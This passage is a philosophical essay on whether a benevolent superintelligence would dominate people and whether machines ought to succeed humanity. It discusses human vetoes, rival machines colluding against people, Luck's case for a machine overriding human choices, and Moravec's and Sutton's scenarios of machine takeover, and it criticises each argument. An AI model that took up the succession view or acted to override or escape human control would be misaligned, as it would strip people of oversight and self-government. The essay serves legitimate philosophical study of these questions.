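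The example of the kind slave-owner cannot settle whether power over someone is objectionable in itself, because the owner also wrongs the slave by ranking above him and treating him as property. A better test is a town where a machine controls the only gate. The machine has always let people through, no human can give it orders, and nobody in the town ranks above anyone else. The residents would surely still want a way to open the gate themselves. This suggests that Pettit is right to object to the power itself, though it doesn't show how much weight the objection should have.

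### A machine that cannot want to harm people

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that could never want to act against people. He admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, and his two answers are hard to reconcile. His first answer is that we would still be at the machine's mercy, because it could "eat" us if it wanted to. His second is that people could be free if the machine's design made it incapable of ever wanting to. However, he doubts that anyone could build this limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with it would be a genuine agent.

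His first answer works for a machine that could want to harm people but never does. Such a machine is like a kind slave-owner who never wants to hurt anyone, but only because of his character. A machine that *cannot* want to harm people is different, because if a giant in unbreakable chains has no power over the villagers, it is hard to see why a giant that cannot intend to hurt them would have any.

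Pettit's work gives some support to this comparison. He says that people who do not know they have the means to interfere lack the power to do so, so power depends partly on what is in someone's mind. He also says that an agent's ability to interfere may vary with how "psychologically congenial" it finds interfering. However, Lovett and Pettit (2019) insist in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that kindness is not enough, because protection has to hold across possible changes in what the powerful party wants. But if this machine's wishes cannot change in the relevant way, there is no such change to protect against.

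A power that can never be used therefore does not seem to be power over anyone, at least if people imposed the limit, can check that it works and know that the machine cannot remove it. Such a limit would be more like a constitution than a master's goodwill. The doubt about agency is weaker. In *Freedom, AI and God*, a direct reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024) points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents.

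However, people would not be free just because the machine was unable to want to harm them. It might sincerely believe that they would be better off if it stopped them from climbing mountains or marrying the wrong person. Pettit regards such paternalism as a clear case of domination, even when it is well meant. Sparrow also warns that a machine with permanently fixed motives might have a fixed idea of people's interests that they did not share.

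To leave people free, the machine would have to be unable to want to overrule them in choices that were properly theirs, even for their own good. It would then be more like an extremely powerful tool than a ruler. But people often disagree, so it would need some way to decide whose instructions to follow, and anyone with unchecked power to give it orders might become everyone else's master.

### Courts, rival machines and a human veto

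People might not need to change the machine's goals if they could limit its actions. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligence with a restricted public job, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. A constitution limits its authority, human institutions can suspend or replace it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Even assuming that the machine is trying to do its job, Rost concludes that it would still dominate people.

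Rost compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Politicians can see whether the bank has met its inflation target, question its governor and change its mandate. They may know less economics than the bank's staff, but they know enough to judge its work. But a court might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence had broken the law, or to enforce a ruling against it. When human officials have too much power, people can reform their offices. Rost argues that this would not work if the problem came from the difference in ability.

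One might object that Rost reaches this result by imagining a machine that nobody can supervise. He replies that his standards are not rigged, because existing institutions pass some and fail others. That is a fair defence of the standards, but the result still depends on how far the machine's abilities exceed people's. His argument is much weaker against a machine that is better than people at most things but whose work they can still check.

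A human veto would also have to work in practice, as Rost emphasises. Suppose parliament could switch off a machine that ran every hospital, but doing so would kill thousands of patients within a day. Its members might use the veto to stop a massacre, but they would hardly use it over a dispute about waiting lists. The veto would be more useful if they kept enough trained doctors and administrators to run the hospitals without the machine. That would be expensive, and people would be tempted to save the money after every year without a problem.

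Rost thinks several superintelligences with different goals might do better than one, because they could check one another. Pettit favours a similar division of power among courts, legislatures and other bodies. But rival machines might have no stake in human freedom, whereas human judges live under the laws they uphold. People might no longer depend on one machine's goodwill but still depend on the others' willingness to protect them.

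The machines might also join forces. Pettit gives the example of someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave, the group dominates the newcomer before anyone has spoken. If they don't know this, there is only a danger that the group will come to dominate the newcomer. By this standard, rival machines would protect people only if the machines could not count on one another's support against people. That may be hard to arrange among machines that can exchange plans almost instantly.

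### Children, patients and citizens

People already live under superior power in many ways, and some of it seems acceptable. A patient under anaesthetic is in the surgeon's power, but she usually agreed to the operation beforehand, other surgeons can judge how well it went, and she can take the hospital to court. Citizens cannot defeat an army by themselves, but the state needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who are citizens too. A superintelligence that needed nobody's help would not face this check.

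Children are a better example for people who would accept a kind machine. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents cannot give children proper care and intimacy without having some power to dominate them. She thinks parents should choose the least dominating way to raise their children. Luck concludes that people should not want to be so free that nobody could ever dominate them for the right reasons.

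Luck illustrates this with two possible futures. In both, people grow decadent and decide to attack alien civilisations so that nothing can threaten their luxury. In one, their friendly superintelligence cannot act against their interests, and they destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, though the people in it are less free.

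The second future is surely better, but this does not show that anyone needs a master. Pettit would also allow a government to stop its citizens from attacking others, provided that the citizens could control the government's power and contest its use. The example supports uncontrolled power only if no such government could stop the attack. Childhood is also temporary, and Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. He does not claim that people are too immature to govern themselves.

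Luck objects that if people should not want anything to dominate them, it seems they should not want even a perfectly good God to exist, since God could interfere in their choices and they could not stop him. Some people would accept this conclusion, but those who hope there is a God must either deny that his power is domination or accept that domination is sometimes worth having. Either answer might also apply to a friendly machine, although believers would have to trust that a company's engineers had made something comparably good.

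### Comfort at the price of freedom

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. Welfare can sometimes outweigh freedom. For example, a woman whose child was dying of cancer might reasonably accept a kind machine's rule in return for a cure. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, although he thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed".

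Her consent would not settle the matter for her neighbours, who might refuse the same bargain, or for her grandchildren, who could not withdraw from it if the machine had become too powerful to remove. A fairer comparison would also include the cures that people could find with less powerful machines, perhaps more slowly. The case for accepting a master is strongest when there is no other way to avoid a disaster.

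If Sparrow is right, aligning a superintelligence with human values would not be enough to make it acceptable, unless those values included people's control over their own lives and the machine could not take that control away. Luck compares the decision to build one with boarding a plane. People normally accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended without deaths, they could refuse to board without working out the odds, assuming staying behind was not worse.

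Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all, and he calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction. Calling this work a distraction goes too far. Lovett and Pettit accept that someone with a kind master may be better off than someone with a cruel one, though both are dominated. Other people might build a superintelligence whatever Sparrow advises, so it makes sense to work both on making it kind and on keeping it from becoming anyone's master.

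## Whether machines ought to succeed humanity

Sparrow thinks people should refuse even a kind machine as a master. Supporters of succession think it would be good, or at least not bad, for machines to replace humanity altogether. Butler called machines our successors as a warning, and Shannon said only that he was on their side, but other writers have given reasons to favor succession. Some argue that machines will replace us whatever we do, so we should welcome it. Others argue that machines will be our children, or that they will have better lives than people can. A person could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

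### Moravec and Sutton

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one of the best-known early statements of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, he points out that people pass on culture as well as genes, and that they now store much of that culture in libraries and computers. Culture still needs people, but he predicts that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, because culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next.

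Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described how machines might succeed humanity. Robots would do nearly all the work by about 2050, and people would live on taxes paid by automated companies. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to leave Earth and compete in space with robots that had outlived the companies that built them.

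In a Wired interview the following year, published in Platt's *Superhumanism*, Moravec said that the retirement would not last, because the machines in space would eventually want the Earth too. He said their takeover would be "swift and painless". He thought the machines would be interested in people as their ancestors and might recreate human civilisation in a simulation. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

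Richard Sutton is the most prominent recent supporter of machine succession. He won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Jack Clark's *Import AI 340* (2023) summarises a talk in which Sutton said that humans could arrange a comfortable retirement if they managed the change carefully. But Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* also quotes him as saying that machines may "displace us from existence".

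In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton ranked the arrival of designed intelligence with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, he said, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. This contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because companies train today's AI models on enormous amounts of data and cannot fully explain how the results work.

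### Welcoming what will happen anyway

Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable. With a further step from "inevitable" to "welcome", the argument runs as follows:

1. No government or shared plan controls what humanity does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
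4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI, or to people whose minds AI has enhanced.
6. People should welcome what they cannot prevent.
7. So people should welcome the succession.

In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) said that if AI is the inevitable next stage of the universe, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

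But inevitability does not make a thing good. Death is inevitable, but nobody has to be glad about it, and doctors are right to postpone it. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so its inevitability cannot make it good. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons and still wanted to know what kind of change was coming. He said a Russian who was tired of the tsar should have asked the same question before supporting a revolution.

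The forecast may also be wrong. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the lack of a world government does not make every technology unstoppable. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up, though, because whoever builds it could gain far more. The claim that power goes to the most intelligent has the same gap as Turing's prediction that machines would take control. Sutton's conclusion also covers both machines and enhanced people taking charge, which are very different futures. If enhanced people end up in charge, humanity will have changed, but machines will not have replaced it.

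Sutton also makes a more practical argument. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior status, because they might eventually assert themselves as our successors. This risk is a reason to treat AI decently, but not to hurry the succession or accept extinction.

Both men also say that people should be free to choose, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability. Moravec told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that anyone who disliked the boulder would get used to it. But he also said he only wanted to offer a choice. People would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that could learn, then one that seemed to understand them. Buying these robots would not mean choosing the end of the human race.

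### Machines as our children

Moravec called robots "a continuation of us" and said that they would no more make humanity extinct than children make their parents extinct. His argument has two premises:

1. When children take their parents' place, nothing has gone wrong.
2. Intelligent machines will be humanity's children in every way that matters.
3. So when they take humanity's place, nothing will have gone wrong.

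The comparison of machines to children has some merit. Adoptive parents pass on a language, a sense of humour and a way of life, but no genes. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, it would surely be better to leave behind machines that loved music than to leave nothing. Moravec made a similar point when he said that biological people would sooner or later face something they could not survive.

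But much depends on what the machines inherit. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that humanity's record was poor, so he was open to change. That is a reason to want something better, but it does not show that machines would be better. Sutton also suggested that people could choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring, but calling them offspring won't affect what they do.

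Moravec's own forecast gives reason to doubt that machines would keep human values. In his 1994 account, companies build laws into their robots. When a company fails and abandons its robots in space, they no longer answer to voters or tax collectors. They redesign themselves, the old laws matter less over time, and natural selection determines which robots survive. He expects most of them to stay decent, because beings that live forever need a good reputation to trade with one another. But a robot could earn that reputation by treating only other robots fairly. In the same account, he says stronger machines may routinely absorb people who wait too long to become machines themselves.

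The comparison with children also leaves out whose children the machines would be. Many families have heirs in an ordinary generation, but if machines inherited the Earth, a few companies would have made the heirs and everyone else's line would end. A couple hoping for grandchildren could reasonably feel that someone else's children had replaced theirs.

John Danaher makes a milder argument in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He thinks that creating artificial offspring could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after those people died. This is a reason to make machines that resemble us in the right ways, but it doesn't require humanity to die out.

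Some technologists hope to become machines themselves by uploading their minds. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their minds to computers instead. If an upload were the same person as the original, people would survive by uploading, and machines would not have succeeded them. Nobody knows whether it would be the same person or only someone who remembered that person's life.

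### Shiller's case for better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the most carefully argued case for machines succeeding humanity, without relying on inevitability or kinship. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with everything that matters morally in natural ones, including consciousness and the ability to love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody can satisfy.

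Shiller then considers what people owe to future generations. Most of us think it wrong to make their lives much worse for a small gain now, as we may be doing by heating the planet. But under a different climate policy, different couples would meet and have children, and the people who will live in the hotter world would never exist. It is therefore hard to say that the current policy harms them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the policy is still wrong, the reason may be that future people will have worse lives than others could have had in their place.

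Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this should also accept its positive counterpart, which is the first step in his argument:

1. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
2. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans and make more efficient use of the same resources.
3. Humanity could die out in comfort, for example by having fewer children in each generation.
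4. So humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to artificial beings.

He rules out force and suicide, and he does not think anyone should lose the right to have children. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do and leaves open whether it is a duty. These limits make the proposal much less frightening but also unlikely to succeed, because humanity would continue if even a small minority kept having children.

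Shiller answers several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He replies that designers could include the right amount of both, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already done so. Another is that people would rather use medicine to improve themselves. He replies that building a good life from scratch is probably easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. If variety is valuable, he argues, artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do. He adds that a small number of humans could stay on in their own communities.

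### Whether anyone would enjoy those lives

None of this applies to machines that have no experiences, because a being that feels nothing cannot have a happy life. Whether machines can be conscious is unsettled. Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed to be and said it was. But the lack of such a proof is not evidence that the robot is conscious, and a model trained on human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any.

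Shiller accepts that doubt about machine consciousness is reasonable, but he warns that people who rely on it have not answered the moral question and may have to face it if science removes the doubt. He is right, and it would be a mistake to reject succession only because today's machines might feel nothing.

Doubt about whether machines are conscious is a reason to wait before replacing people. Suppose a human life is worth 5, and an artificial life that uses the same resources is worth 20 if the machine is conscious and nothing if it is not. Someone who cared only about the average result would replace people as soon as the chance of consciousness rose above one in four. But if the machines were not conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy anything or notice the mistake. Waiting keeps the choice open. People could live beside the machines and study them for a few centuries, which is a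 short delay if the future is as long as supporters of succession hope.

Shiller's other assumption, that designers could leave out human vices, looks weaker than it did in 2017. The break-ins of 2026 showed that companies could not reliably control their models' behavior. Companies also build AI mainly to do work that customers will pay for, and a machine that does its work well may not have a good life. Even if Shiller is right about the beings he imagines, his argument doesn't justify replacing humanity with the ones that companies are likely to build.

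### Adding machines without removing people

Shiller argues that people shouldn't create artificial beings and carry on living alongside them, because resources are finite and whatever humans use is lost to beings who could do more with it. How much this matters depends on how much there is to share. In this table, one share of resources supports either a human life worth 5 or an artificial life worth 20.

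| Total shares | Shares kept for humans | Total value | Loss compared with no humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 75% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,850 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 2,000 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 19,998,500 | 0.0075% |

Keeping humanity would involve a real loss if machines had to share a crowded Earth with people, but a tiny one if they could live in space, where nearly all the Sun's light goes unused. Under Shiller's own principle, people should make sacrifices only when the improvement is *great* and the sacrifice is comparatively small. Once machines have nearly everything, removing the last humans would sacrifice the whole species for a very small improvement.

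Someone who wanted the highest possible total happiness would replace humans with happier machines. But by the same reasoning, those machines should die out as soon as anyone could design slightly happier ones, and so on without end. Most people don't think about lives this way. Parents would be horrified by an offer to exchange a contented child for a happier one, and their reaction would not come from miscalculating the total happiness.

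### What happened to the chimpanzees

The rise of humans was bad for chimpanzees. People cut down much of their forest, hunted them and locked them in laboratories. There may have been a million or more chimpanzees a century ago, and there are now perhaps a few hundred thousand.

The rise of humans brought medicine, music and mathematics, as well as slavery and factory farms. People who think it was good overall are judging their own species. If they are right, a change can be good overall even though it is terrible for those it displaces. Someone who opposes succession therefore needs to show more than that people would lose by it.

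But humans could have had medicine and music while leaving chimpanzees far more of their forest. Much of the harm was not needed to achieve anything valuable, so the good results do not excuse it. The best outcome would have been for humans to rise while leaving chimpanzees in peace, and something similar may be true of machines and people.

Unlike people, chimpanzees also had no way to agree or refuse. A chimpanzee that foresaw all this would have had good reason to resist, even if an impartial judge would have been glad to see it fail, and it is not obvious that the chimpanzee should have sided with the judge.

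### Taking the human side

Supporters of succession often say that preferring humans is mere prejudice. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). *Science and Speciesism* explains that he used it to mean a bias in favour of one's own species and against the interests of other species. Singer repeats in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that this bias is like racism and sexism in important ways.

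The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death. In a summary quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says his opponents make "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". If people claimed to be the most important things in the universe, others could fairly ask for proof. But things matter to people and other creatures, not to the universe, and people who ask how they should live are asking as human beings. Williams therefore thought that "she's a human being" could be a good reason to help someone, without any list of her abilities.

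Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded, well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. Some humans find the aliens' reasoning convincing and want to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask these people was which side they were on. People who hold the succession view are in almost exactly the same position, with machines in place of the aliens.

Williams's opponents have a good reply. The College of Charleston's *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* points out that people can criticise speciesism without adopting the point of view of the universe. Someone who thinks animals matter as much as people also holds that opinion as a human being. Asking which side someone is on would also be an ugly argument if a racist used it. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams, but discusses the philosopher Julian Savulescu's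 complaint that Williams underestimated how much speciesism resembles racism.

Loyalty to one's own kind can justify some forms of favoritism but not others. A mother may rescue her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's child to get hers a place at a good school. Similarly, people may refuse to die out for the sake of happier machines without denying that a machine's suffering would matter. The charge of speciesism is fair against someone who would torture a conscious machine for fun, but much weaker against someone who refuses to be replaced.

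A case against replacement can also rest on the interests of those already alive, rather than on their species. Billions of people have plans, friends and families, and many want grandchildren. Singer's principle of equal consideration gives full weight to those interests, and a machine that nobody has built has no interests to frustrate. Shiller would reply, correctly, that we also care about future people who may never exist. But his principle applies only when the living would lose comparatively little, and for many people the end of humanity would not be a small loss. Once conscious machines existed, they would have claims of their own, so this argument favours sharing the world with them over keeping them permanently subordinate.

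### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asks why people come to believe that AI should replace humanity, setting aside whether they are right. Kulveit thinks ideas often spread because they relieve mental discomfort. People who build AI have usually heard that it could end in disaster, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that human achievements will count for less, and want to be on the winning side. Believing that replacing humanity is a noble step forward can relieve all of this discomfort at once.

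It is hard to tell how many people think machines ought to succeed humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor". When one speaker said that AI could remain just a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The event was by invitation only, so it is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls technologists of this kind "cheerful apocalyptics". Even a few people with this view could matter. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, notes that so few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs carry unusual weight.

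Several readers objected to Kulveit's approach. Richard Ngo thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write a similar essay about people who fear AI. Another reader mentioned Tyler Cowen's suggestion that such fears appeal to people partly because they seem to offer secret, important knowledge. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of pessimism. But he still thought questions about value were so difficult that people could find impressive reasons for almost anything. He also thought hardly any philosophers endorsed the forms of succession he had described.

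The objection is fair, because a comforting belief may also be true. The philosopher Shiller defended replacement in 2017, before most of the pressures Kulveit describes had built up, and his argument needs an answer whatever his motives were.

Kulveit's best criticism, which does not depend on psychology, is that supporters of succession often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for the kind that is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. He would rather people became much wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand anything over. One reader thought even this conceded too much, since most people would not want their descendants to dwindle away even if humanity had no room left to improve. A wiser humanity might well agree with that reader, and Kulveit's proposal would leave it free to refuse succession.
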